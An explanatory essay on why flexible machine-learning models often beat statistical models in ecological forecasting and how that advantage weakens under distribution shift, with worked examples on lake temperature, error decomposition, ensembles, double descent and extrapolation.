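# Why flexible machine-learning models can outperform statistical models in ecological forecasting, and where that advantage fails under non-stationarity

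## Ecological forecasting, its models and non-stationarity

Ecological forecasting is the prediction of living systems at times or in places not yet observed, ideally with an estimate of the prediction's likely error. Ecologists have tried to predict where species will live, the timing of seasonal events such as leaf opening, population sizes, invasions, crop yields, fish stocks, water quality, forest carbon and disease outbreaks (Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues, 2015, *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*). Some forecasts reach a few days ahead, while others, such as maps of where a tree species could grow late in this century, reach several decades.

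The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) forecasts the severity of the toxic algal blooms that can fill western Lake Erie in summer, for use by water managers and public health officials. NOAA's *Moderate Harmful Algal Bloom Predicted for Western Lake Erie in Summer 2026* (2026) put the coming bloom at 3.5 on a severity index, with a likely range of 3 to 4.5. The early-season forecast uses two statistical models that relate past blooms to the amount of phosphorus or water that the Maumee River delivered between March and July (NOAA, 2026).

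How far ahead a forecast looks also affects how it should be used. For bluetongue, an insect-borne disease of livestock, *Spatio-temporal machine learning for multi-horizon prediction of bluetongue outbreaks* recommends treating a forecast five to six months ahead as an early sign of raised risk, useful for planning and preparation, rather than as a trigger for intervention. Nick Reich, a biostatistician quoted in the Hariri Institute's *From Prediction to Practice* (2026), points out that an outbreak forecast, unlike a weather forecast, can change what it predicts.

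Lake temperature is a convenient running example. *What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts?* (Olsson, Carey and colleagues, 2025) analysed an open forecasting contest that used data from the National Ecological Observatory Network (NEON), a set of monitored sites across the United States. During 2023, teams submitted 100,475 forecasts from 28 models for seven lakes. Each forecast covered the next 30 days and could use only information available on the day it was issued. The targets were the daily mean temperature of the top metre of water and its dissolved oxygen. Teams could use a weather forecast made of 31 alternative runs, along with past lake measurements, which covered less than seven years at every site.

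Petchey and colleagues define the ecological forecast horizon as the distance in time, space or another dimension beyond which forecasts are no longer good enough to use. The horizon depends on the measure of quality and on a threshold, preferably chosen by the user. In an earlier set of lake forecasts, *Near-term forecasts of NEON lakes*, the typical error grew from 0.60 °C one day ahead to 2.17 °C at 35 days. A manager who can accept an error of 2 °C therefore has a horizon of less than 35 days, while one who needs errors within 0.5 °C cannot use even the one-day forecast. Petchey and colleagues also calculate a spatial horizon of just over 600 km for North American bird communities, and suggest that ecologists could state other horizons in degrees of warming.

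Some limits lie in the ecosystem and would remain with a perfect model. Where dynamics are chaotic, a small error δ₀ in the estimate of today's state grows exponentially at a rate λ, the Lyapunov exponent, and reaches the largest tolerable error Δ after roughly

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

When small errors in the starting state grow exponentially at a rate λ, measuring that state ten times more precisely extends the forecast horizon by only about 2.3/λ. Errors seem to have grown this way in a Baltic Sea plankton community that researchers kept in a laboratory tank for about eight years, where forecasts of its species stayed accurate for 15 to 30 days.

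### The families of model

A linear regression predicts the response as a weighted sum of the inputs, plus random error whose distribution the analyst chooses beforehand. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) does the same for a time series, using its past values and past errors as the inputs, usually after differencing to remove a trend. Both are statistical models in the classical sense that Pichler and Hartig (2022) describe in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning*: the analyst writes down an idealised account of how the data arose and uses it to calculate the probability of the data, confidence intervals and p-values.

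A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces the straight line for each input with a smooth curve and adds the curves up. The fitting procedure penalises wiggliness, so a curve bends only where the data support it. The model lets the effect of one input depend on another only if the analyst specifies that interaction.

Random forests and boosted trees are both built from decision trees. A decision tree repeatedly splits the data at thresholds, such as an air temperature of 18 °C, and predicts the average response within each final group. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each grown on a random resample of the data with a random subset of the inputs available at every split. Boosting adds trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost, a widely used program for boosting, often appears in ecological comparisons.

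A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum and applies a non-linear function to it. With enough units, the network can approximate almost any relationship. Deep networks have many layers, and some are designed for particular kinds of data, such as recurrent networks for sequences.

Process-based models represent the mechanisms that drive a system. A process-based lake model, for example, calculates how much heat crosses the surface from sunlight, wind, humidity and air temperature, and then how the water column mixes. These models still need data to set their parameters. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Aware Conditional Inference for Spatiotemporal Ecosystem Carbon Flux Prediction*, note that the parameters of process-based carbon models often come from a limited number of sites or vegetation types, which restricts how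 well the models transfer elsewhere.

Researchers disagree about where statistics ends and machine learning begins. The lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that shrinks its coefficients, was classed as machine learning in the lake contest, while Petchey and colleagues classify a neural network as "statistical". In *Machine Learning approaches in Ecological Forecasting*, Deyle counts nearest-neighbour forecasts and locally weighted linear regression as machine learning, and by that definition ecologists have used it for thirty years.

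### Scores and baselines

For a continuous quantity the commonest score is the root-mean-square error,

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²],

where ŷᵢ is the prediction and yᵢ the observation. It has the units of the thing predicted (the lake errors of 0.60 and 2.17 °C are RMSEs), and the squaring makes a few large misses count heavily. R² rescales the squared error by the spread of the observations:

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)².

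R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and can fall below zero on new data if the observed average would have predicted better. Some papers use the same name for the squared correlation, which cannot be negative and ignores constant bias, so a forecast that is exactly three degrees too warm every day would still score 1. Under either definition, the same error in degrees gives a higher R² across a set of very different sites than at a single site where the temperature varies little.

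Ecologists mostly evaluate predictions of whether a species is present using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen occupied site gets a higher predicted value than a randomly chosen empty one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so Petchey and colleagues warn that readers used to a scale from 0 to 1 think AUC values are better than they are. AUC also depends only on how a model ranks sites, so a model could rank every occupied site above every empty one and still give badly wrong probabilities.

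None of these scores rewards an honest statement of uncertainty. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does. If F is the cumulative distribution that the forecaster issues and y the value that then occurs,

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − H(z − y)]² dz,

where H is a step from 0 to 1 at the observed value. Zero is perfect, the units are those of the response, and for a forecast with no spread the score reduces to the absolute error. Take two forecasts of 20 °C with normal distributions, one with a standard deviation of 1 °C and the other of 3 °C. If the lake turns out at 20 °C, the narrow forecast scores 0.23 and the wide one 0.70. At 23 °C the narrow one scores 2.44 and the wide one 1.81. Confidence pays when the forecaster is right and costs dearly otherwise.

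Interval coverage is a simpler check on the same thing. Over many forecasts, 80% of observations should fall inside the 80% intervals. A lower share means the forecasts are overconfident, while intervals that capture more than 80% are too wide to be much use. In the lake contest, 80.4% of observations fell inside XGBoost's 80% intervals, compared with 96.2% for one combination of several models.

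Forecasters compare a model's score with that of a baseline, a naive forecast that a useful model should beat, because some patterns are easy to predict, such as a lake being warmer in July than in March. Olsson and colleagues used a persistence baseline, which repeats the last observation, and a day-of-year baseline, which takes the average for that date in earlier years and uses the spread of those past values as its uncertainty. Persistence performed better for the first three days of the 30-day forecast, and the day-of-year baseline performed better for the rest. Skill is the improvement over a baseline. Averaged over the year, only 10 of the 28 submitted temperature models beat the day-of-year baseline, the best of them by 0.22 °C of CRPS.

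However, a model's skill relative to the baseline can rise without the model improving. The models gained most over the baseline at lakes where 2023 differed most from earlier years, notably two in North Dakota that were unusually warm in May and June. Olsson and colleagues think this is probably because the calendar average did badly there. As the climate moves away from the historical record, a baseline built from that record becomes easier to beat.

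### Training conditions and forecast conditions

Let X stand for the inputs to a model, Y for the response and f(X) for the prediction. Write P for the joint distribution of X and Y that produced the training data, and Q for the distribution that holds where or when the forecast applies. With a loss L, such as the squared error, the model has two expected errors:

R_P(f) = E_P[L(Y, f(X))] and R_Q(f) = E_Q[L(Y, f(X))].

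Ordinary cross-validation, which holds back random portions of the data and predicts them from the rest, estimates R_P, but a forecaster needs R_Q. The two are equal if P and Q are the same. Any difference between P and Q is called a distribution shift.

To see where a difference can arise, factorise the joint distribution:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X).

Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the conditions that occur. Conditional shift is a change in P(Y|X), and in particular in the response to be expected from the same conditions. (Sun and colleagues call them forcing shift and response shift.) For squared error the expected loss under Q splits accordingly:

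R_Q(f) = ∫ Q(x) { [m_Q(x) − f(x)]² + v_Q(x) } dx.

Here m_Q(x) is the average response at conditions x, and v_Q(x) is the scatter around that average, which no model using only these inputs can remove. Covariate shift changes the weights Q(x), and conditional shift changes the target m_Q(x) from the one the analyst fitted.

Covariate shift alone can increase forecast error considerably. For example, a lake model might have an RMSE of 1 °C on ordinary days and 4 °C on very hot days, because hot days were rare in training. If very hot days make up 5% of days, the overall RMSE is 1.3 °C. If their share rises to 30%, the overall RMSE rises to 2.3 °C, even though neither the lake's physics nor the model has changed. Where Q includes conditions that never occurred under P, prediction is extrapolation, because the training data provide no direct check on f there.

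*FLUXtrapolation* (Fries, Jung and colleagues, 2026) is an ecological test of this kind. Its data come from 207 towers, clustered in North America and Europe, that measure the carbon and water passing between vegetation and the air. Researchers use such towers to estimate the same exchanges for the rest of the land surface. In the hardest of three tests, the model trains on the cooler sites and predicts these exchanges at the 40 sites with the highest average annual temperature, so the inputs shift towards warmer conditions. Fries and colleagues use the term covariate shift more loosely than some textbooks, which reserve it for cases where P(Y|X) stays fixed. The looser usage suits ecology better, since warm sites also tend to differ from cool ones in ways that no input records.

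The longfin smelt, a small fish of the San Francisco Estuary that does better in years of high river flow, is an example of conditional shift. Saffarinia, Hobbs and colleagues (2026), in *Time‐varying flow–ecology relationships for an endangered fish population*, compared its abundance with river outflow in three periods. Outflow accounted for 71% of the variation in abundance before non-native clams invaded in the late 1980s and disrupted the food web, 64% from 1988 to 2002, and 40% from 2003 to 2020. Abundance fell from period to period, but the slope of its relationship with outflow barely changed (1.21, 1.13, 1.19). A model fitted to the early years would have tended to predict too many fish from a later year's outflow. It is less certain how much the effect of flow itself has weakened. When Saffarinia and colleagues fitted models that allowed this effect to change over time, only 3 of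 12 estimated effects changed, while the rest were roughly constant and often weak.

The smelt also show that the line between the two shifts depends on what the analyst has measured. If U is a driver missing from the inputs, then

P(Y|X) = ∫ P(Y|X,U) P(U|X) dU,

and a change in U changes the response to X even if the underlying biology is constant. Clams are such a driver for the smelt; soil and understorey plants are for the flux towers. A plainer case appears in *Impulse Response Functions for Nonlinear, Nonstationary, and Heterogeneous Systems*: the same rain produces a sharper peak of runoff from wet ground than from dry. To a model that has only rainfall, that is conditional shift. Add soil moisture as an input and much of it becomes covariate shift, which the model can handle as long as the training data include both wet ground and dry.

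Non-stationarity is change over time in the conditions, the relationships, or both. Warming lakes and invaded estuaries are non-stationary. Using a model on a different continent from the one it was fitted to also involves distribution shift, even if neither place has changed.

Pichler and Hartig give the usual explanation for machine learning's predictive advantage over statistical models, which is that it combines greater flexibility with automatic, data-driven control of complexity. This control works by checking predictions against held-back data or by averaging many models fitted to the same data, and in either case the data come from P. The explanation therefore accounts for a low R_P. Pichler and Hartig write that predictions outside the training distribution are as challenging for machine learning as for other approaches. Ecologists who forecast a changing world need a low R_Q, and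 they disagree about whether an advantage gained under P persists under Q, and about what takes its place if it does not.

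## The case for flexibility and automatic complexity control

Pichler and Hartig build their explanation on an argument by the statistician Leo Breiman. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs x into responses y, and described two cultures of data analysis. Analysts in the data modelling culture use classical statistical models. They assume a particular process inside the box, estimate its parameters and test whether it fits the data. Analysts in the algorithmic modelling culture treat the inside as unknown, look for any function f(x) that predicts well, and judge it on held-back data. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture.

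Breiman had come to his view as a consultant. In the mid-1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead, and there were seven years of readings on more than 450 meteorological variables. The team ran large linear regressions on the first five years, dropped the weaker variables, added squares and interactions of the ones that remained, and pruned again. On the last two years the final predictor gave too many false alarms, and the project failed. One weakness of the procedure is easy to see in hindsight. An interaction could enter only if both of its variables had already survived a screening on their separate linear effects, so a variable that mattered only in combination with another had little chance. (Breiman regretted that nobody could repeat the project with newer tools, so there is no proof that they would have rescued it.)

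Checking the fit afterwards does not reliably catch such mistakes. When Breiman simulated a regression with seven inputs and a controlled amount of non-linearity, the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the non-linearity was extreme. An analyst can therefore follow accepted practice and still forecast with the wrong equation. Pichler and Hartig add that one reason the equations tend to be simple is that the likelihood of a complicated model is hard to calculate. Machine learning does not require a likelihood, so it can fit almost any shape, but it loses the p-values and confidence intervals that a likelihood provides.

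### Bias, variance and noise

Splitting the expected error into parts shows what that freedom is worth. Suppose the response at conditions x is Y = m(x) + ε, where m(x) is the average response and ε is noise with mean zero and variance v(x). A different training sample D would have produced a different fitted model f̂_D, so let f̄(x) be the average of f̂_D(x) over all the samples the analyst might have drawn. The error of one prediction is then

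Y − f̂_D(x) = ε + [m(x) − f̄(x)] + [f̄(x) − f̂_D(x)].

Square both sides and average over new observations and training samples. The cross-products vanish, because the noise in a new observation averages zero and is independent of the training sample, and because f̂_D(x) averages f̄(x) by definition. This leaves

E[(Y − f̂_D(x))²] = [m(x) − f̄(x)]² + E_D[(f̂_D(x) − f̄(x))²] + v(x),

or bias squared, plus variance, plus noise. A straight line fitted to a hump-shaped response is biased however many observations it gets. A deep decision tree can follow the hump, but it has high variance: in Breiman's experiments, removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce quite a different tree.

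Flexibility alone can easily make a forecast worse. At some x, the line might have a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 0.2, while the tree has a squared bias of 0.3 and a variance of 4. Leaving out the noise, which is the same for both, the line's expected squared error would be 2.2 and the tree's would be 4.3. The case for machine learning therefore depends on reducing the tree's variance without increasing its bias.

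An analyst could instead reduce the line's bias by adding terms, but there are many to add. Twenty predictors have 20 linear terms, 20 squared terms and 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 products of pairs, for a total of 230 coefficients, not counting the intercept. Products of three predictors would add another 1,140. For 30 predictors and terms up to the fourth degree, Breiman puts the total at about 40,000.

Each coefficient added to a least-squares regression increases the average variance of the fitted values, which is pv/n for p coefficients, n observations and constant noise variance v. With 300 observations and v = 1, a model with 20 linear terms and an intercept has an average variance of 0.07. The model with all 230 terms and an intercept has an average variance of 0.77, nearly as much as the noise, and has no unique solution with fewer than 231 observations. The analyst also can't try every subset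 of the 230 terms, since there are about 10⁶⁹. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning in Ecology* (Pichler, 2024) likewise notes that the number of possible combinations limits how many effect shapes and interactions anyone can test in hand-built models.

Some ecological relationships consist mostly of interactions between variables. Whether a bee visits a flower may depend on how well the length of its tongue matches the depth of the flower, in which case neither measurement alone predicts visits well. Pichler reports that machine-learning algorithms recovered this kind of trait matching in plant–pollinator networks better than statistical models did.

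### How the algorithms control complexity

Some of the control is internal to the algorithm. Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, is the resampling and averaging at the heart of a random forest. Because the algorithm draws each sample of n observations with replacement from the original n, a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct observations, and the trees differ. Let each tree's prediction at x have variance σ², and let any two trees have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of B trees is

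(1/B²)[Bσ² + B(B − 1)ρσ²] = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B.

With σ² = 4, ρ = 0.3 and B = 500, this variance is 1.2 + 0.0056, or about 1.21, compared with 4 for a single tree. Averaging does not change the bias, because the average of trees built in the same way has the same expected value as each tree, although in practice the resampling adds a little bias. The ensemble in the invented example therefore has an expected error of 0.3 + 1.21 = 1.51, lower than the line's 2.2. If the line's squared bias were 1 instead of 2, its expected error would be 1.2, lower than the ensemble's.

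Adding more trees soon makes little difference. Going from 500 to 5,000 would reduce the variance by only 0.005, because the 1.2 comes from the correlation between trees. This is why a random forest also restricts each split to a random subset of the inputs. If one input is much stronger than the rest, every bagged tree tends to split on it first, and the trees make similar mistakes. Excluding that input from some splits makes each tree less accurate but improves the average, because the trees' errors become less correlated. If the variance of each tree rose to 5 but the correlation fell to 0.1, the average of 500 trees would have a variance of 0.51.

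Breiman compared single trees with random forests on ten data sets, and the forests made fewer errors on every one. They cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising printed letters and from 11.2% to 5.5% in classifying radar returns, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% in predicting diabetes. This is fairly direct evidence that complexity control helps explain the advantage of flexible models, since both methods use trees and differ mainly in the forest's averaging and randomisation.

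Boosting works from the other end, starting with a model that is too simple:

F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + ν h_m(x).

For squared error, each new tree h_m is fitted to the model's current residuals, yᵢ − F_{m−1}(xᵢ), and its contribution is multiplied by a learning rate ν, often 0.1 or less. If each tree could reproduce the residuals exactly, a learning rate of 0.1 would still leave 35% of the original residual after ten trees and 0.5% after fifty. Real trees fit the residuals much less closely. Successive trees can keep fitting a pattern that persists in the residuals, so their contributions add up, whereas an accidental split in a single tree adds only a tenth of its fitted value. The number of trees effectively sets the balance between bias and variance, from high bias with few trees to high variance with many, and the analyst stops adding them when the error on held-back data stops falling.

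Tree depth also controls the model's complexity. A tree with a single split uses only one input, so a sum of such trees is an additive model, much like a GAM with steps instead of smooth curves. Two levels of splits allow interactions between two inputs, three levels allow interactions among three, and so on. The analyst chooses the depth but does not have to specify which inputs interact.

Ridge regression and the lasso both shrink coefficients towards zero. Ridge minimises the sum of squared errors plus λΣβⱼ², while the lasso uses the penalty λΣ|βⱼ| instead. Suppose two inputs are uncorrelated and scaled so that the squares of each add up to one, ordinary least squares gives them coefficients of 3.0 and 0.4, and λ = 1. Ridge halves both coefficients, to 1.5 and 0.2. The lasso subtracts 0.5 from each and stops at zero, giving 2.5 and 0, so it drops the weaker input.

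Deliberately shrinking an estimate sounds like a way to make it worse, and it does introduce bias. But take a true coefficient β = 1 that least squares estimates without bias and with variance s² = 1. Ridge divides the estimate by 1 + λ, so its expected squared error is

[λ/(1 + λ)]²β² + s²/(1 + λ)².

At λ = 1, the squared bias and the variance are each 0.25, so the total error is half that of the unbiased estimate. In a comment published with Breiman's paper, the statistician Brad Efron argued that all the new algorithms must be doing something similar. If a method with more adjustable parameters than data points predicts well, he wrote, it must be using some form of biased estimation.

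The best λ in this example is s²/β², which depends on the coefficient the analyst is trying to estimate. Pichler and Hartig describe the usual solution, external complexity control, in which the analyst tries many settings and uses held-back data to choose among them. The standard procedure is nested cross-validation. The analyst divides the data into, say, five parts, sets one aside and splits the other four into folds. After using those folds to estimate the error of every candidate setting, the analyst refits the model with the best setting on all four parts and scores it on the part set aside. This is repeated until each of the five parts has been the test set. With 20 candidate settings and five inner folds, the procedure takes 505 fits. The outer loop is necessary because the lowest of 20 noisy error estimates is usually low partly by luck, and so understates the error of the chosen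 setting.

### Why very large neural networks do not overfit

The argument so far assumes the classical U-shaped error curve, in which bias dominates when a model is too simple and variance dominates when it is too complex. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) describes a different pattern in large neural networks, called double descent. Test error first falls as the model grows, then rises until the model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and can fall again beyond that size. The same pattern can appear over the course of training in a network of fixed size.

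When Pichler and Hartig wrote their review, they believed that simpler algorithms did not behave this way. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that the 2019 paper that made double descent famous had also found it in random forests, and that physicists had described it thirty years earlier. It even occurs in linear regression, where one can calculate it. Take p independent, normally distributed inputs and, where many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, choose the set with the smallest sum of squares. The expected variance of a new prediction is

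vp/(n − p − 1) for p < n − 1, and vn/(p − n − 1) for p > n + 1.

With n = 100 observations and v = 1, the variance is about 1 for 50 inputs, 10 for 90 and 98 for 98. Once inputs outnumber observations, it falls again, from 11 for 110 inputs to 0.11 for 1,000. When p is close to n, passing through every noisy observation almost always requires huge coefficients. With many more inputs than observations, countless sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and the smallest ones spread the noise across many inputs. Choosing the smallest coefficients also shrinks the real signal, so bias can rise as variance falls, and the second descent in error does not always end below the error of the best small model.

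In the linear case, an explicit rule selects the smallest of the perfect fits. A neural network trained in the ordinary way has no such rule. Infinitely many settings of its weights fit the training data, and *Compressive Sensing* (2026) notes that many of them predict badly on new data. The usual hypothesis is implicit regularisation. Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps calculated from random batches of data, seems to reach simple solutions without an explicit rule favouring them.

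Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, developed a way to measure the implicit penalty that training places on a network's complexity. They treat the trained weights as if they minimised the training error plus an unknown penalty, then solve for the penalty whose gradient would exactly cancel the remaining gradient of the training error. The method recovered the known result that stopping gradient descent early acts like a ridge penalty. They also found ridge-like effects from dropout, the practice of randomly switching off units during training. Some of a network's complexity control therefore works like a ridge penalty, even though the analyst never specified one.

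The training algorithm may not be the main reason large networks generalise. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew network weights at random until one set happened to fit the data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a theorem to similar effect. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data, and a larger one of width W and depth D is drawn at random from all those that fit the n observations. Ignoring logarithms, the probability that the larger network misses the truth at a new input by more than a set tolerance is at most about wdWD/n. This is because the small network can be embedded in the large one in a great many ways without changing what it computes, so good solutions far outnumber bad ones among the networks that fit.

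This guarantee weakens when training labels are noisy. If a share ε of the labels is corrupted, Madhow and Wang can bound the probability of a miss only at roughly Wε, where W is the network's width. For a network 100 units wide with 1% of labels corrupted, the bound is about 1, which guarantees nothing, and most ecological records are considerably noisier than that.

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, address noise more directly and give training a larger role. They distinguish the directions in which training changes a network's outputs from those in which it does not. They prove that errors in the second group, where much of the noise ends up, cannot affect predictions on test data. In the first group, a real signal pushes the weights the same way from batch to batch, while random fluctuations push them back and forth. After 10,000 steps, consistent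 pushes of one unit add up to 10,000, while random ones add up to about 100.

No single explanation yet covers these results. Wilson regards it as an open question why larger networks are more strongly biased toward simple solutions than smaller ones, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory, describes the field as "plural rather than unified by a single theorem". The results do share an assumption. Madhow and Wang need inputs drawn independently from one distribution, and Litman and Guo need training and test cases to be exchangeable. Breiman had already named independent draws from a single distribution as the one assumption in the theory of algorithmic models. All of this theory is about R_P, as defined earlier.

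Many ecologists can do without deep learning. Pichler and Hartig see little evidence that deep networks outperform random forests and boosted trees on small tables of measurements, the form most species and population data take. They expect deep learning to be useful mainly for images, sound and other large, unstructured data.

### Can statistical models do the same?

Very little of this argument is specific to machine learning. Statisticians developed ridge and lasso penalties for regressions with too many predictors, and a GAM penalises wiggliness. Wilson's example of a well-behaved flexible model is a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵. The penalty on each coefficient grows with the power of x, so the model uses the higher powers only if they are needed to fit the data. In simulations on three problems of varying complexity, this polynomial matched or outperformed both a quadratic and an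 unpenalised 15th-order polynomial at every sample size. Wilson considers "trade-off" the wrong word for bias and variance, because a model like this can have little of either.

Even averaging works for statistical models. Breiman describes a study of toxic chemicals in which bagged logistic regressions predicted significantly better than a single one. His best-known comparison is of models predicting the survival of 155 hepatitis patients. Assuming that every patient survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. A logistic regression on all 19 variables had an error rate of 17.4%, and a random forest 12.3%. But a logistic regression on just one variable had an error rate of 15.7%, so simplifying the regression removes about a third of the forest's advantage. This comparison somewhat favors the regression, since Breiman knew which variable to use only from the forest's results. Still, the full regression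 had no complexity control, and part of the forest's advantage over it came from that control rather than from flexibility.

Efron warned in his comment that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because it is easy to put less effort into tuning a dull old standard than an exciting new method. The same objection applies to any comparison between a carefully tuned boosted model and an untuned regression.

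The objection is right about the principle, and it makes the label "machine learning" less important than the two properties behind it. But the problem of the 230 terms remains, because a penalty can only shrink terms that the analyst included. In a GAM, the analyst has to specify the interactions, whereas a tree-fitting algorithm searches for them, splitting on a second input within a branch only where that reduces the error. Statisticians do have automatic procedures for choosing terms or averaging over models. Pichler notes that these are criticised for producing false positives and biased effects, which matters a lot for testing hypotheses but less for forecasting alone. A regression that included every interaction, penalised all of them and tuned the penalty by cross-validation would effectively be machine learning.

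If this explanation is right, flexible models should have the largest advantage when there are many inputs, strong interactions and plenty of data. A penalised GAM or regression should do about as well when a few inputs act more or less additively, or when the record is short. These predictions make the explanation testable. Without them, every success for machine learning could be credited to flexibility and every failure blamed on poor tuning.

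### Relationships that vary within the record

The best argument for flexible models is that they can learn how relationships change if those relationships already varied during the training period. This is true even though such models fit the details of the past closely, which might seem to make them the first to fail when relationships change.

Let X be a predictor and Z a place, a season or a regime, such as the years after an invasion. An additive model predicts g(X) + h(Z), so a change in Z shifts the prediction by the same amount at every X. A model with interactions predicts f(X, Z), so the effect of X can vary with Z. Suppose that each extra degree of warmth increases tree growth by one unit at wet sites and reduces it by one unit at dry sites, with equally many sites of each kind and the same range of temperatures. A regression with a single temperature slope estimates that slope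 as roughly zero, wrongly implying that warmth does not matter. Adding a separate term for moisture does not help. A decision tree that splits on moisture first and then on temperature within each branch recovers both responses without anyone having to suspect the interaction beforehand.

Not every change requires an interaction term. The slope of the longfin smelt's response to river flow stayed nearly the same, so an additive step for each period would capture most of the decline. Rain and soil moisture do interact in their effect on runoff, because the same rain produces a sharper peak on wet ground than on dry.

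Neural networks have a version of the same ability. They learn a measure of how similar two conditions are, and Wilson emphasises that this measure can vary across the input space. He calls it "non-stationary", meaning that it varies across inputs, not over time. A network could therefore treat two days that differ by one degree as interchangeable in July but as very different around the date the ice melts.

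A flexible model can learn different relationships for different regimes only if the data include an input that distinguishes the regimes, or one closely related to it, and enough observations from each. If drought years make up 5 of the 40 years in a record, the model learns the drought response from only those five years. The calendar year is a poor substitute for the real driver. A tree can split at 1988 and fit different relationships before and after, but it will treat every later year like the last regime in the record, which works only while that regime lasts.

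Complexity control cannot make up for conditions missing from the training data, since a model can make absurd predictions at temperatures absent from the record without worsening its cross-validation score. Pichler and Hartig acknowledge that this limit applies to both machine-learning and statistical models. They attribute it partly to inputs that are correlated with the real causes but are not causes themselves, and they expect the best level of complexity to be lower outside the range of the data than within it. They suggest that constraining models with ecological or mechanistic knowledge could help.

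David Cox, another statistician who commented on Breiman's paper, had made a similar distinction. He conceded, somewhat reluctantly, that a black box might sometimes be the better choice for predictions in situations directly similar to those in the data, and he thought real-time flood forecasting was probably one such case. But he observed that people often want predictions for quite different conditions, such as the future course of an epidemic that has just begun. He thought those predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

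## The case for simple and process-based models when conditions change

Cross-validation selects the model complexity that predicts best under conditions like those in the historical data. Critics of flexible models accept this but argue that forecasts for changed conditions need a different complexity, usually a lower one.

Pichler and Hartig expect the same. They sketch prediction error against model complexity for classical machine learning and deep networks, each when interpolating and when extrapolating. For both, extrapolation error is usually higher and reaches its minimum at a lower complexity. Added flexibility can bring the bias close to zero within the range of the data, but outside it some bias remains however flexible the model is, and the amount depends on how closely the new conditions resemble the old ones. Since added flexibility still raises the variance, it stops reducing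 the total error sooner than it does in interpolation.

Suppose an analyst has 100 observations spread evenly between 10 and 20 °C, with a noise variance of 1, and is choosing between a straight line and a cubic curve. Averaged over the record, the variance of the fitted values is 0.02 for the line and 0.04 for the cubic, so cross-validation will favour the cubic if it reduces bias even slightly. At 24 °C the variance is about 0.1 for the line and more than 10 for the cubic. The cubic might still be the better choice if the true response kept the same cubic shape beyond 20 °C, because the line's bias would grow too. But the analyst cannot tell from the record whether it does. If the shape changes at 21 °C, the cubic's forecast at 24 °C has about a hundred times the variance of the line's and may be no less biased.

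Some ecologists have reached similar conclusions from field data. Gregr, Palacios and colleagues, in *Why less complexity produces better forecasts*, evaluated models of kelp habitat against independent data. In 2016 slides on the same models, Gregr concluded that independent data test forecasting skill more accurately than cross-validation, and that simpler models are probably better for forecasting potential habitat. In 2015, *Spatial Transferability of Habitat Suitability Models of Nephrops norvegicus among Fished Areas* found that a model's fit to lobster burrows on one fishing ground poorly predicted how well it would transfer to another, and recommended simpler regressions or GAMs for new areas.

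Models can also be made simpler by using fewer predictors. In 2013, *Improving Transferability of Introduced Species' Distribution Models* compared models of an invasive seaweed that predicted its invaded range from its native range, and the reverse. Models with a reduced set of predictors transferred better than matching models with all eight. The reduced models must have transferred better in all eight pairs compared, because the p-value of 0.0078 is the lowest the test can give for that number of pairs.

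A third option is to remove interactions, though the evidence for this is weaker. *Interaction Effects Do Not Consistently Improve the Transferability of Species Distribution Models* (2026) tested boosted trees and MaxEnt, a popular machine-learning method for records of where a species has been seen, with and without interactions. Interactions were expected to help by letting the effect of one condition depend on others, but they brought no consistent improvement. This counts against the idea that interactions make models adaptable, but it doesn't show that removing them helps.

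### What models predict beyond their data

A species' growth might rise steadily from 0 at 10 °C to 20 at 20 °C, the highest temperature in the training data. Almost any model can fit these data, and cross-validation would hardly distinguish between models, but the forecaster needs a prediction for 24 °C.

A decision tree puts every temperature above its last split into the same group, so a tree that predicts a response of about 20 at 21 °C can predict the same at 40 °C. A random forest averages such trees, so it can never predict a response higher than the highest one in its training data. The predictions of boosted trees also level off above their last split. A linear regression with a slope of 2 per degree continues to rise at that rate.

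How a GAM extrapolates depends on its penalty. Beyond the data there are no observations to fit, so the curve takes whatever shape minimizes the penalty. The usual penalty is on curvature, so the curve continues in a straight line at its last slope. If the penalty is on slope instead, the curve flattens, and if it is on the size of the curve itself, the prediction drifts back towards the overall average. From the Bottom of the Heap's *Extrapolating with B splines and GAMs* (2020) demonstrates all three with mgcv, a widely used program for fitting GAMs. The settings also affect the stated uncertainty. Two of the demonstration's curves had the same curvature penalty and straight-line continuation, but the intervals were much wider, and more realistic, when the penalty extended past the data. Another GAM program, generalized-additive-models, lets the user choose whether to continue the curve,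 straighten it, hold it constant or repeat it periodically (*Univariate spline with extrapolation*).

The activation function, the non-linear step inside each unit, plays a similar role in neural networks. The most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proved that a two-layer ReLU network's predictions quickly become linear along any direction leading out of the training data. Such a network would predict roughly 28 if it had learned the slope well. With tanh units, which level off at both ends, predictions tend towards a constant, according to *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022).

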